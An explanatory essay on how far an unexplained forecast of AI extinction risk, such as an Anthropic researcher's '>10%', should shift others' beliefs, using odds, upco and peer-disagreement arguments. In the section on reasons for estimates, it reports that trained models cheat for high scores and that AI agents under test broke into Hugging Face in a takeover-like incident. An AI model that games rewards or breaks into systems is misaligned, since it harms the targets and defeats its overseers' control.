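# How much an unexplained forecast of existential risk from AI should change other people's beliefs

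## What does a bare estimate of AI risk say?

People who build or study artificial intelligence often state a probability that it will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. This figure, informally called p(doom), is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim on a scale from 0 to 1. Speakers tend to give it in one line of an interview or social media post, without the evidence or argument that produced it. A probability given this way is a bare estimate. Listeners must decide how much weight to give it, knowing that the speaker may well understand the subject better than they do.

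The practice reached a mass audience through Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, on September 8, 2026, and explained why on X. He had spent three years at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. According to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, he accused both companies of racing towards "self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that is smarter than the most capable people and can improve itself. He also wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

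Evan Hubinger replied within a day. He leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of whether AI systems will keep to human intentions as they become more capable. He wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

### What the two researchers stated and left out

Hubinger clearly stated the event he was forecasting, which is the death of every human. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and considers extinction estimates useless, credited him for this clarity because others in the field use "existential risk" to mean very different things. The forecast covers the next ten years, to 2036. Its figure, ">10%", is only a lower bound, so a person who believes 11% and a person who believes 90% could both write it. The estimate is Hubinger's own. He wrote "we" about the belief that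 AI could kill everyone and "I" about the number, and Financial Express noted that Anthropic had issued no such forecast.

He did give some reasons in the same post, writing that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. In a follow-up, which the British station Gaydio quoted, he called the risk from present models low. His worry, as the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Sztuczna inteligencja unicestwi ludzkość?* also reported, was superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He thought this was happening faster than he and his colleagues had expected.

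Together, the posts outline an argument that the danger lies in future systems, which may arrive soon and which nobody yet knows how to control. But they do not show why the risk would be 10% rather than 2% or 60%. Hubinger did not say how likely superintelligence is within the ten years, or how likely an uncontrolled one would be to kill everyone rather than simply take charge. He also did not say whether the figure allows for governments stepping in, or what evidence would make him lower it.

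Coxon gave no number. "Could kill us all" is compatible with a credence of 0.1% or 90%, and the sentence is about what other people believe. Samuel Marks, who leads scalable oversight at Anthropic (research on supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), added a claim of the same type. He wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could come in the next few years, and that employees are more concerned the more senior they are.

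Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon offered no documents, no specific incidents, no project to shut down and no law to pass. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) called the warnings impossible to validate or appraise, but also called it reckless not to take them seriously, because the people giving them see models the public has not seen. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* was more sympathetic to Coxon and found a definite argument in the thread. It read the thread as arguing that the safety work at both companies is real but inadequate to the pressure on it, and that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. That argument gives a reason to worry about incentives, but it doesn't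 yield a probability either.

Hubinger had reasons for his estimate. In November 2025 he had published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, in which he judged most current language models to be pretty well aligned. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports his view that the difficulty lies in overseeing systems smarter than people, and that nobody has yet seen how present methods fare at that. Whether an estimate is bare therefore depends on what the listener received with it. Most people who saw ">10%" in a headline that week got the number without the argument that a colleague who had read the internal document would have had.

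Some readers were not even given the right estimate. The summary at the top of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* gave a chance above 10% that AI could wipe out humanity "this decade". This combines Hubinger's probability with Coxon's deadline and shortens the period from ten years to about four.

### Different numbers for different questions

Similar estimates were already circulating when Hubinger's appeared. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) and *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) listed estimates by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, Elon Musk, the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI. *The Problem*, an essay on why AI endangers humanity, includes two more remarks by Hinton. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center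 and joined OpenAI's board in the week of the controversy, gave two figures later in 2026, one in the lectures in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) and the other in an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

| Speaker | Figure | Event | Deadline or condition, as reported | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | above 10% | AI kills all humans | next ten years | CBS News |
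| Hinton | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction | none | Axios |
| Hinton | 10% | AI wipes out humanity | next 20 years | *The Problem* |
| Hinton (April 2024) | above 50% | "the existential threat" | none | *The Problem* |
| Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none | Axios |
| Musk | about 20% | p(doom), not defined further | none | Scribner |
| Yampolskiy | 99.99% | p(doom), not defined further | none | Scribner |
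| Christiano | about 50% | AI takeover | if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can | Christiano |
| Christiano | 1 in 3 | superintelligence able to overthrow the government exists | within a year, without a slowdown | Patel |

Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, is missing from the table because he declines to give a figure, saying that any guess is a wild one. But he also calls doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", which gives anyone who has estimated the probability of a nuclear holocaust a ceiling for LeCun's probability of doom.

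Hinton agrees, and told CNN in August 2026 that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess" and reporting a gut feeling. This presumably applies to his own estimate of 10–20%. It is a strong reason not to read anything into the difference between 10% and 20%, but a weaker reason to dismiss the figure as a rough statement of his view, because even a guess in that range is far from Yampolskiy's near certainty and from Lambert's view that complete extinction is too improbable to be worth discussing.

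The forecasts in the table differ most in the events they describe. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) define an existential outcome as one from which humanity could never recover its full potential, including extinction, permanent disempowerment by AI systems and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. They reserve "catastrophic" for harm to roughly a tenth of the world's population, with recovery still possible. Amodei's "really, really badly" could describe either kind of outcome. Scribner also reproduces a chart from an expert survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, which puts the likelihood of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5%. That figure is close to Musk's 20% but is for a different event.

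Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, but many other kinds would leave people alive. A consistent person's probability of existential catastrophe must therefore be at least as high as their probability of extinction. The difference between the two events may be the whole reason Hinton gave both 10% and "more than 50%". He may also have changed his mind between the two remarks, and the quotations aren't enough to tell.

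Deadlines matter in the same way. Suppose the chance of extinction over ten years were 10% and the yearly risk were constant. The risk would then be about 1% over one year, 4% over four years and 65% over a century, since the chance of surviving ten such decades is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Nobody in this debate believes the yearly risk is constant, but the example shows how much an estimate can depend on its deadline. In the discussion of *There's a new chart template that is better than "P(doom)"* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant recalled that the philosopher Toby Ord's influential estimates ran to the end of the century. Another replied that most discussions of p(doom) now seemed to look ten years ahead or less, and described people who expect human-level AI to be hard to align but doubt that today's language models lead to it. Such people can, without contradiction, give a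 low figure for 2030 and a high one for 2100.

The risk also depends on what people do in the meantime. Christiano gives his even odds for a world that builds AI as fast and as easily as it can. He hopes for better and expects a lower risk with realistic policy, though still an exceptionally high one. Most people state no condition, so a listener can't tell whether their figure already assumes a treaty or slowdown that the figure may help bring about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone, makes this his first objection to p(doom) in a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*. He wants the probability of doom given a course of action. But a condition can also mislead. A commenter under the thread pointed out that "doom if we build superintelligence with present techniques" may greatly overstate the danger, because whoever builds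 it will use the techniques available by then.

Yudkowsky also objects that people who give the same number may have very different pictures of the world. Two engineers, Ruth and Owen, might both say there is a 12% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years. Ruth thinks superintelligence has a 15% chance of arriving in that period and an 80% chance of killing everyone if it does. Owen thinks it has an 80% chance of arriving and a 15% chance of killing everyone if it does. Both pairs multiply to 12%. If a company announced a working superintelligence tomorrow, Ruth's estimate would rise to 80% and Owen's only to 15%.

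The opposite case, different numbers and no disagreement, may describe Hubinger and Christiano. Suppose that both men thought the following (the figures are invented, and leave out any risk from slower development):

- There is a 60% chance that companies rush to superintelligence within ten years.
- If they do, there is a 50% chance that AI takes over.
- If AI takes over, there is a 40% chance that it kills everyone.

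If asked about takeover in a rush, both would answer 50%, which is Christiano's figure. If asked about extinction within the decade, both would multiply the three probabilities and get 12%, which Hubinger could report as ">10%". Neither has published such a breakdown, so whether they agree is unknown, but their numbers are no reason to think they disagree.

### Numbers, reasons and derivations

A forecast can be a bare number, a number with reasons, or a number derived step by step. Musk's 20% estimate, as the press reported it, is a bare number.

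Christiano spent three evenings giving reasons for his 50% estimate. He argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. He also points to an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the company Hugging Face, and says it unfolded much as a takeover attempt would. A listener can examine each of these claims, but the 50% can't be calculated from them, and another person could accept them all and estimate 30%.

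Hubinger's September posts fall between a bare estimate and an explained one, because they give a few sentences of reasons but don't visibly connect them to the figure of ">10%". Lambert could reply to the point about recursive self-improvement, though he had no comparable way to reply to the figure. He argued that human bottlenecks and the uneven abilities of AI systems will make the returns from self-improvement far smaller than the laboratories expect.

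In a derivation, the speaker splits the event into steps, gives each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the probabilities. Ruth's 12% is a two-step derivation, as is a proposal in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion to replace p(doom) with the probability of human-level AI and the probability of doom given human-level AI. Someone who accepts Ruth's 15% but thinks her 80% should be 30% can redo the multiplication and get 4.5%. Another participant in that discussion objected that splitting the number may not make it better supported. If Ruth can't say why she believes 80%, her derivation is only the product of two bare estimates.

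People disagree about whether bare numbers belong in public debate at all. But numbers have one advantage over words such as "unlikely" or "could", as the LessWrong post with Yudkowsky's thread concedes. People mean different things by these words, and a range of numbers at least puts their estimates on a common scale.

### Credence, prior, odds and likelihood ratio

Working out how much an estimate should change a listener's belief takes a little probability theory, which an example about rain can explain. One morning, a woman thinks there is a 20% chance of rain. This is her prior, meaning her credence before she takes a given piece of evidence into account. She then sees her neighbour leave with an umbrella. She knows from long observation that he carries it on 90% of rainy days and 30% of dry days.

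The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here it is 90% divided by 30%, or 3. To use it she needs her credence in the form of odds, the probability of the claim divided by the probability of its negation. A credence of 20% is odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. The rule is a single multiplication:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

So odds of 1 to 4 become odds of 3 to 4. To convert these to a probability, she divides the first number by the sum of both, which gives 3/7, or about 43%. Counting days gives the same answer. Of 100 such mornings, 20 bring rain, and the neighbour has his umbrella on 18 of them. The other 80 stay dry, and he has it on 24 of those. Rain therefore follows on 18 of the 42 umbrella mornings, which is also about 43%.

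She never learns why he took the umbrella. He may have read the forecast, or his knee may ache in damp weather. She only needs to know how much more likely he is to carry it on rainy days than on dry ones. If he carried it every day of the year, the ratio would be 1, and seeing it would leave her estimate of the chance of rain at 20%.

Some differences are also easier to see in odds than in percentages. Hubinger's 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and going from there to 50% multiplies the odds by 9. Going from 99% to Yampolskiy's 99.99% adds less than one percentage point, but it multiplies the odds by 101, from 99 to 1 up to 9,999 to 1. Justifying that move would take far stronger evidence than justifying the move from 10% to 50%.

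For someone reading Hubinger's post, the neighbour's umbrella corresponds to a person in his position writing ">10%". The reader already has a prior probability, perhaps a vague one, that AI will kill everyone within the decade. The likelihood ratio is the probability of such a post if that will happen, divided by its probability if it won't. The woman at the window could work out her two percentages from years of mornings, but the reader has no such record from which to estimate these probabilities.

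## How far should a number alone move a listener?

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 2% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years. She then learns only that a researcher in Hubinger's position puts the chance at 10%. (Hubinger wrote ">10%", but an exact figure simplifies the arithmetic.) In odds, her estimate is 1 to 49 and his is 1 to 9. What she should now believe depends on what she assumes about him, and the highest answer below is about eighty times the lowest.

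| What the listener does | Her odds multiply by | New credence |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the report as uninformative | 1 | 2% |
| Treats it as somewhat likelier if extinction is coming | 1.5 | 3% |
| Takes the geometric mean of the two odds | 2.3 | 4.5% |
| Takes the plain average of the two credences | 3.1 | 6% |
| Defers to the speaker | 5.4 | 10% |
| Combines separate evidence, from a shared prior of 1% | 11 | 18% |
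| Multiplies the two odds together (upco) | 0.11 | 0.2% |

### The report as evidence

As with the neighbour's umbrella, the listener can multiply her odds by the likelihood ratio of what she has heard. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, consider this the correct method for anyone who can supply the two probabilities in the ratio. People usually can't. Someone who has just met a professor from a distant university, for example, has never considered how likely that professor was to hold a given credence. The paper therefore treats the other rules as shortcuts.

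If the speaker would say 10% either way, the ratio is 1 and the listener stays at 2%. This could be true even of a clever, honest speaker. He may have settled on the figure years ago and not revisited it, or he may be a gloomy person who would give it whatever the state of the technology.

For the ratio to be above 1, something has to connect what he says today with what happens over the next decade. He can't see the future, so the connection has to run through some present fact that he knows about and that bears on it. Suppose the fact is whether his company's unreleased models are resisting control, and that the listener believes the following (the figures are invented):

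- If extinction is coming, there is an 80% chance that the models are resisting control. If it isn't, there is a 40% chance.
- If the models are resisting, there is a 70% chance that he says 10%. If they aren't, there is a 20% chance.

If extinction is coming, the probability that he says 10% is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 60%. If it isn't, the probability is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 40%. The likelihood ratio is 60/40, or 1.5, so her odds rise from 1:49 to 1.5:49, which is a credence of about 3%.

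If she inspected the models herself and found them resisting, the ratio would be 80/40, or 2, and her estimate would rise to 3.9%. His remark is weaker evidence than the fact behind it, because he might have said 10% even if the models weren't resisting. However sincere he is, as long as that fact is his only evidence about the future, the ratio for his remark can't exceed 2.

By the same figures, her credence should fall to 1.3% if he says something else, because the ratio would then be 40/60. A listener who would raise her estimate whatever an insider said should have held a higher one before he spoke. If she settled on 2% knowing that people in his position tend to say about 10%, she has already counted this evidence and shouldn't count it again.

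### Adopting the speaker's number

People defer completely to some sources. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives the example of his local weather forecaster. If she puts the chance of rain at 60%, so does he. He defers to her information because she has everything he has and more. He also defers to her judgment, meaning the way she forms opinions from that information. He shouldn't trust her judgment if she is drunk, even though her information is as good as ever. If he has secretly been seeding the clouds, she lacks a fact that he has, so he should still rely on her judgment but believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding.

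In the AI example, a listener who defers moves to 10%. Easwaran and colleagues describe a situation in which deferring would be right. Two people pool what they know and agree on a credence, here 2%. One then gathers more evidence, perhaps by working inside an AI company for a year, while the other learns nothing new. When he returns with 10%, he knows everything she knows and she trusts his reasoning, so she should adopt his figure. His new evidence has multiplied the odds by 49/9, or about 5.4.

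Few readers of Hubinger's post are in her position. They never agreed on a figure with him beforehand, and some of them know things he may not have considered, such as how slowly their own industry adopts new technology. Elga himself thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable. He would believe his forecaster if she predicted snow, but if she predicted a rain of eggplants he would conclude she had gone mad. Similarly, a listener might move from 2% to 10% on a researcher's word but refuse to move to 99.99%.

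### Meeting the speaker partway

The plain average of the listener's 2% and the forecaster's 10% is 6%. That would be the right answer if both had the same evidence, exactly one of them had read it correctly, and each was equally likely to be the one. The listener would then give each figure a 50% chance of being right, and 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%. If she thought he was three times as likely as she was to have read the evidence correctly, she would get 0.25 × 2% + 0.75 × 10% = 8%.

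The geometric mean of two people's odds is the square root of their product. For the listener's odds of 1/49 and the speaker's odds of 1/9, it is 1/21, which is a credence of 1/22, or about 4.5%. This rule suits two people who have judged the same evidence and erred by equal factors in opposite directions. Here, the listener's odds would have to be too low by a factor of 7/3 and the speaker's too high by the same factor.

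The plain average and the geometric mean differ most when the listener starts with a very small number. If she had started at 0.01% instead of 2%, the plain average would be 5%, almost as high as before, even though her starting number was two hundred times smaller. The geometric mean would be 0.3%. When one probability is very small, the plain average depends almost entirely on the larger one.

Averaging can also make the result depend on the order in which people speak, as Easwaran and colleagues point out. Suppose a second researcher says 20%. If the listener averages with the first researcher and then with the second, she goes from 2% to 6% to 13%. In the opposite order, she goes from 2% to 11% to 10.5%. If she waits and averages all three credences at once, she gets 10.7%. Order also matters if she takes geometric means one at a time. Whichever rule she uses, the second researcher should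 count for less if both rely on the same sources.

Their most serious complaint is that an average always lies between the numbers that go into it. The philosopher David Christensen, whom they quote, imagines a doctor who is 97% confident that she has worked out the right dose of a drug. She asks an equally qualified colleague to work it out independently, and the colleague is 96% confident in the same dose. Averaging would lower the first doctor's confidence to 96.5%, even though her colleague's agreement is a reason for her to be more confident.

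### Adding separate evidence together

The doctors' case has a less obvious counterpart at the low end of the scale. Suppose the listener and the speaker both started at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. The listener read the published research and moved to 2%. The speaker worked inside a laboratory, and what he saw there moved him to 10%. Suppose also that neither has seen any of the evidence that moved the other.

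Her evidence took the odds from 1/99 to 1/49, which multiplies them by 99/49, or about 2. His took them from 1/99 to 1/9, which multiplies them by 11. Someone who had seen both would apply both factors to the starting odds:

1/99 × 99/49 × 11 = 11/49

Odds of 11 to 49 correspond to a credence of 11/60, or about 18%. This is higher than either person's credence, although neither has made a mistake. Each found reasons to be more worried than they were at the start, but didn't have the other's reasons.

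The calculation assumes that the speaker's evidence is separate from the listener's. If he has also read the published research, his 10% already includes its effect, and she should move only to 10%. A researcher at an AI company has presumably read at least some of what outsiders read, so on these assumptions the answer lies between 10% and 18%, but she can't tell from the number alone how much their evidence overlaps.

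### Upco

The method in the last example is a version of upco, short for "updating on the credences of others". Easwaran and colleagues introduced the name in 2016. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, studied the rule further for cases in which a person hears opinions without the evidence behind them. In its simplest form, the listener multiplies her odds by the speaker's:

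new odds = listener's odds × speaker's odds

With no shared prior in the formula, the running example multiplies the listener's odds of 1/49 by the insider's odds of 1/9, giving odds of 1/441. Hearing an alarmed insider say 10% would therefore lower the listener's estimate of the risk from 2% to about 0.2%.

This happens because simple upco treats 50% as the neutral figure. A report above 50% counts as evidence for the claim, a report below 50% counts as evidence against it, and a report of exactly 50% leaves the listener where she was. The rule agrees with Bayesian updating if the listener's expectations fit that pattern. If the claim is true, the probability that the speaker reports a credence q must be proportional to q. If the claim is false, it must be proportional to 1 − q. (Both may also contain some further factor that depends on q, such as a general fondness for cautious answers,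 as long as it is the same in both cases and cancels.)

Easwaran and colleagues illustrate this with a speaker who rounds to the nearest tenth. If the claim is true, he says 0% with probability 0, 10% with probability 1/55, 20% with probability 2/55, and so on up to 100% with probability 10/55. If the claim is false, these probabilities are reversed, so he says 10% with probability 9/55. A report of 10% therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1/9.

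A listener with these expectations thinks the speaker will say 30% on average if AI is not going to kill anyone, and 70% on average if it is. Hearing 10% should therefore lower that listener's estimate of the risk. But hardly anyone should use simple upco on p(doom), because few people expect figures like these from AI researchers.

The rule does better in the setting that Pettigrew and Weisberg examine most closely. Two people are estimating a coin's bias, and both start by treating every possible bias as equally likely. Each tosses the coin 20 times in private. One sees 5 heads and the other sees 15. If they average their opinions about the bias, they get a curve with two humps, one near each person's result, as though the coin were probably biased one way or the other. If they multiply their opinions and rescale so that the total is 1, they get exactly the curve of someone who saw all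 40 tosses, with 20 heads, even though neither described their tosses to the other.

The result depends on which question they answer. Suppose each of them saw 15 heads in 20 tosses and reported only the chance of heads on the next toss. Each would say about 73%. Someone who had seen all 40 tosses would say about 74%, since both sets had the same share of heads. Simple upco would give 88%. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that a slightly adjusted average is the right rule for this question. A p(doom) is more like a forecast of the next toss than an opinion about the coin, because extinction would happen at most once. If two researchers say 10% because each thinks the world's present course carries about a 10% risk, their agreement is a reason to be surer of the 10%, but not to move far from it.

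Upco does avoid the problem of speaker order, since a product is the same in any order. Pettigrew and Weisberg show in *Jeffrey Pooling* that it is the only standard pooling rule for which order makes no difference, if people also update their related beliefs in the usual way.

### The die objection

A fair die shows the weakness of simple upco. Suppose two people look at the die and each says the chance of rolling a six is 1 in 6, or odds of 1 to 5. Simple upco multiplies their odds to get 1 to 25, a probability of 1 in 26. Both people gave the right answer for the right reason, but the combined probability is less than a quarter of it.

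They go wrong because neither has any evidence that the other lacks. Both figures come only from the fact that the die has six equal faces, and multiplying them counts this fact twice. Dividing by the odds that both would have given before learning anything of their own corrects the error: 1/5 × 1/5 ÷ 1/5 = 1/5, which is 1 in 6 again. Easwaran and colleagues use the same correction for friends planning a Saturday trip to a beach in southern California, where they all know that about 80% of days are sunny. If one of them says 80%, the others have learned nothing about Saturday's weather.

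Another remedy is to apply upco to all six faces at once instead of to "six" and "not six". Each person gives every face 1/6, so every product is 1/36, and rescaling returns each face to 1/6. This works for a die because everyone can count the faces, but nobody knows how many outcomes to count for AI. With two outcomes, extinction and no extinction, the running example gives 0.2%. If extinction is one of 20 outcomes and each person spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other 19, it gives 4.1%. Easwaran and colleagues connect this with an old problem in probability theory, that treating all possibilities as equally likely gives different answers depending on how one divides them up, but they don't claim to solve it.

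### How much depends on the baseline

The correction for the die works in general. Call the figure that the speaker would have given before he gathered his own evidence his baseline. Then:

new odds = listener's odds × speaker's odds ÷ baseline odds

Pettigrew and Weisberg show that the two people can start from different priors as long as the listener knows the speaker's prior, their evidence is separate, and they agree on how strongly it bears on the question. For a listener at 2% and a speaker at 10%, the formula gives the following.

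| Speaker's baseline | His evidence multiplied his odds by | Listener's new credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 111 | 69% |
| 1% | 11 | 18% |
| 2% | 5.4 | 10% |
| 5% | 2.1 | 4.1% |
| 10% | 1 | 2% |
| 50% | 0.11 | 0.2% |

Suppose two researchers both say 10% today. One went into AI safety because he already thought the risk was 10%, and nothing he has seen since has changed his mind. The other joined an AI company as a sceptic, at 0.1%, and moved to 10% because of what she saw there. If the listener's evidence is separate from theirs, the first researcher gives the listener no reason to move from 2%, while the second gives her reason to move to 69%. The listener should be wary of the 69%, because it is right only if the sceptic weighed a great deal of evidence without exaggerating any of it. Even so, a forecast of 10% should worry her much more when it comes from someone who didn't expect to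 believe it.

A speaker could tell listeners his baseline without giving his reasons. Pettigrew and Weisberg observe that people whose evidence is too hard to put into words often say that they used to think one thing and have gradually come to think another. A listener would learn much more from "I was at 1% in 2020 and I'm at 10% now" than from "10%".

### When equals disagree

So far the listener has mostly trusted the speaker to reason well, and the uncertainty has been about his evidence. Philosophers have paid more attention to the opposite case, in which two people have the same evidence and one of them must have misjudged it. They call such people epistemic peers. Elga counts someone as a peer on a question if, supposing the two of them turn out to disagree about it, he thinks each is equally likely to be mistaken. (Some of this literature, including a theorem by Robert Aumann, concerns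 people who can learn each other's credences and respond, whereas a bare estimate usually goes in one direction.)

Elga and Christensen hold that someone who disagrees with a peer should move towards the peer's view. Elga argues for this with an example in which two friends who are equally good at judging finishes watch the same horse race. One is confident that horse A won, and the other is equally confident that horse B did. Elga thinks they should give their two opinions equal weight. If the first friend could reasonably be 70% sure that he was the one who got it right, he could reasonably be just as sure after every later disagreement. After many races he could become almost certain that he is the better judge without having learned who won any of them, which Elga thinks is absurd.

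In his account, the probability that people assign to being right should match what they would have assigned before thinking the question through, given the circumstances of the disagreement. This doesn't always mean taking an average. One of his cases, taken from Christensen, is about splitting a modest restaurant bill. If one diner works out a share of $28 and the other works out $280, the first can reasonably be confident that the mistake isn't his. Before doing any sums, he would have said that an answer that looks insane to him is probably wrong.

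Thomas Kelly thinks Elga's equal weight view leaves out the evidence itself. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly (2011) describes two people who share a body of evidence but have credences of 0.8 and 0.2 in the same hypothesis. Suppose the evidence supports 0.2. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5, so the person who read the evidence correctly has to move as far as the person who misread it. Kelly finds this implausible. Once the two learn each other's credences, they have the original evidence as well as two facts about how people judged it, and he thinks all of this should count.

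Kelly also has his own argument that the equal weight view makes unsupported beliefs reasonable too easily. In his example, two peers misread evidence that supports a credence of 0.3, and arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. On the equal weight view, it becomes reasonable for both to adopt the average, 0.8, even though both initial credences were mistaken.

I find Kelly more convincing about what the evidence supports and Elga more convincing about what a person can know during a disagreement.

 

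In the AI example, suppose the listener works at a rival laboratory and has the same evidence as the speaker. If that evidence supports her estimate of 2%, Kelly would say she should move less than halfway towards his 10%. But she can't tell from the speaker's number alone whether she read the evidence correctly. Since he hasn't explained his reasoning, she can only recheck her own.

Kelly accepts that when a person knows only what others believe about a question, those beliefs determine what it is reasonable for that person to believe. Someone who has never thought about AI is nearly in this situation, so the dispute makes little difference to how they should treat an unexplained estimate. It matters more to a reader who has studied the subject and has their own evidence to weigh against the number.

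Elga later conceded, in *How to disagree about how to disagree* (2010), that a rule of always moving towards the other side gives incoherent advice in disputes about disagreement itself, because its supporters would have to move towards people who reject the rule. He therefore exempts only that subject, so the rule's advice about AI risk doesn't change.

### More evidence or better reasoning

The two kinds of trust in these examples fit a distinction that Pettigrew and Weisberg take from the philosopher Ned Hall. A database expert has more evidence than the listener, while an analyst expert is better at working out what the evidence shows. A researcher who has watched unreleased models in testing is a database expert on how they behave. One who has read only public papers, but has thought about them for ten years, may be an analyst expert.

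How a listener should treat a forecaster's baseline depends on whether she values him only for his evidence or also for his judgment. Suppose a researcher has put the risk at 10% from the beginning and has learned nothing since, while the listener puts it at 2%. If she values him only for his evidence, she should divide out his baseline and stay at 2%, because he has no new evidence. If she thinks he reasons better than she does, his baseline is itself informative, and she should move towards 10%, or all the way there if she trusts his judgment completely.

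Pettigrew and Weisberg suggest that a listener can sometimes treat a good thinker's starting view as if it were data. In their example, someone's initial leaning towards a low chance has the same weight as having seen one trial fail. A listener who respects that leaning can combine it with her own by upco, without removing the baseline. They add that she may instead think the starting view worthless, or so good that she should adopt it in place of her own.

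Hubinger is plausibly an expert in both senses, since he leads alignment research at a company with unreleased models. But a listener can't tell from his ">10%" how much of it comes from what he has seen there and how much from his reasoning about public evidence.

### Doubts about the speaker

A listener will usually be unsure which kind of speaker she has heard. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that he deserves full deference, which would put her at 10%, and a 50% chance that his number is uninformative, which would leave her at 2%. She should settle on the average, 6%, only if both kinds of speaker would say 10% equally often.

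Suppose an informed speaker would say 10% with probability 49% if extinction is coming and 9% if it isn't. The ratio of these probabilities is 5.4, which is enough to move a listener with a prior of 2% to the speaker's 10%. She would expect an informed speaker to say 10% about one time in ten. Now suppose an uninformed speaker would say it 40% of the time whatever the truth, because 10% is a convenient round number for "unlikely but frightening". If she initially thinks the speaker is equally likely to be informed or uninformed, hearing "10%" should lower her probability that he is informed from 50% to about 20%, and raise her credence in extinction only to 3.6%.

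So the right update depends on where the speaker started, what he has seen that the listener hasn't, and how reliably his numbers follow the evidence. A speaker could arrive at 10% with almost any combination of these, so a listener at 2% who hears only the number could be right to move up a long way, stay at 2%, or even move down.

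## What do stated reasons add to a number?

When a speaker explains his number, the listener can check some of the reasoning behind it, and who the speaker is matters less. Yudkowsky (2007) argued in *Argument Screens Off Authority* that a listener who fully knows an argument has very little left to learn from the authority of the person making it.

### Argument and authority

His essay describes a man named Arthur who hears two surprising claims about rocks. Arthur thinks the claim from Barry, a famous geologist, is 90% likely to be true, and the claim from Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record, is 10% likely. Neither speaker gives reasons, so Arthur can judge the claims only by who made them.

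Arthur then hears two surprising claims about physics. David supports his with a detailed argument and references, while Ernie's argument relies on several unsupported steps. Both say they have given the best explanation they can. Arthur gives David's claim a 90% probability of being true and Ernie's 10%.

Authority and argument seem to work in the same way until Arthur asks for the information he lacks. Barry and Charles both produce full technical cases, which turn out to be equally good, and their references check out. Barry's fame now gives his claim a minor advantage at best. David and Ernie turn out to have the same credentials, whether strong or weak, yet David's claim is still far more plausible than Ernie's.

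Yudkowsky explains this with a garden sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night. While it is running, there is a 90% chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%. Learning that it is also night doesn't change that answer, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler, which is said to "screen off" the night.

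He thinks expert opinion works similarly. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts who see those arguments come to believe it. An expert's belief is therefore evidence that good arguments exist, which is in turn evidence that the claim is true. A listener who already knows how good the arguments are gains nothing from the belief:

P(claim is true, given the argument and the expert's belief) = P(claim is true, given the argument)

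If Hubinger published everything behind his ">10%" and a reader could weigh all of it correctly, his job at Anthropic would hardly matter. She would adopt whatever probability the argument supported, whether 1% or 40%. Statisticians call this conditional independence, meaning that once the reasons are known, facts about the forecaster add no further information.

Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can stop relying on authority completely. A leading expert is more likely to know of any evidence against a claim, so his continued belief in it offers some reassurance beyond the evidence he states. Judging a step in an argument may also require intuitions that would take someone else thirty years to build. Yudkowsky would trust a statement about probability slightly more from E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who wrote a standard work on the subject, than from himself. But he also says that "algebra trumps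 authority", and that he found a small error in one of Jaynes's books.

### When the listener can't judge the argument

The essay assumes that Arthur understands the technical arguments, which would otherwise be "just impressive noises" to him. That is a large assumption for AI risk. The quality of an argument screens off authority, but most listeners can observe only how convincing they find the argument.

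Suppose a listener gives an argument about superintelligence a 50% chance of being sound before she reads it. She knows that 90% of sound arguments convince her, but so do 60% of unsound ones. She reads it and finds it convincing. Her odds that it is sound go from 1:1 to 1.5:1, or 60%. An expert then endorses it, and she believes that he endorses 90% of sound arguments and only 20% of unsound ones. Her odds multiply by 4.5, which takes her to 87%. The endorsement did more than her own reading, although she had the whole argument in front of her. If she could recognise every sound argument, it would have added nothing. (The arithmetic assumes that she and the expert don't tend to make the same mistakes.)

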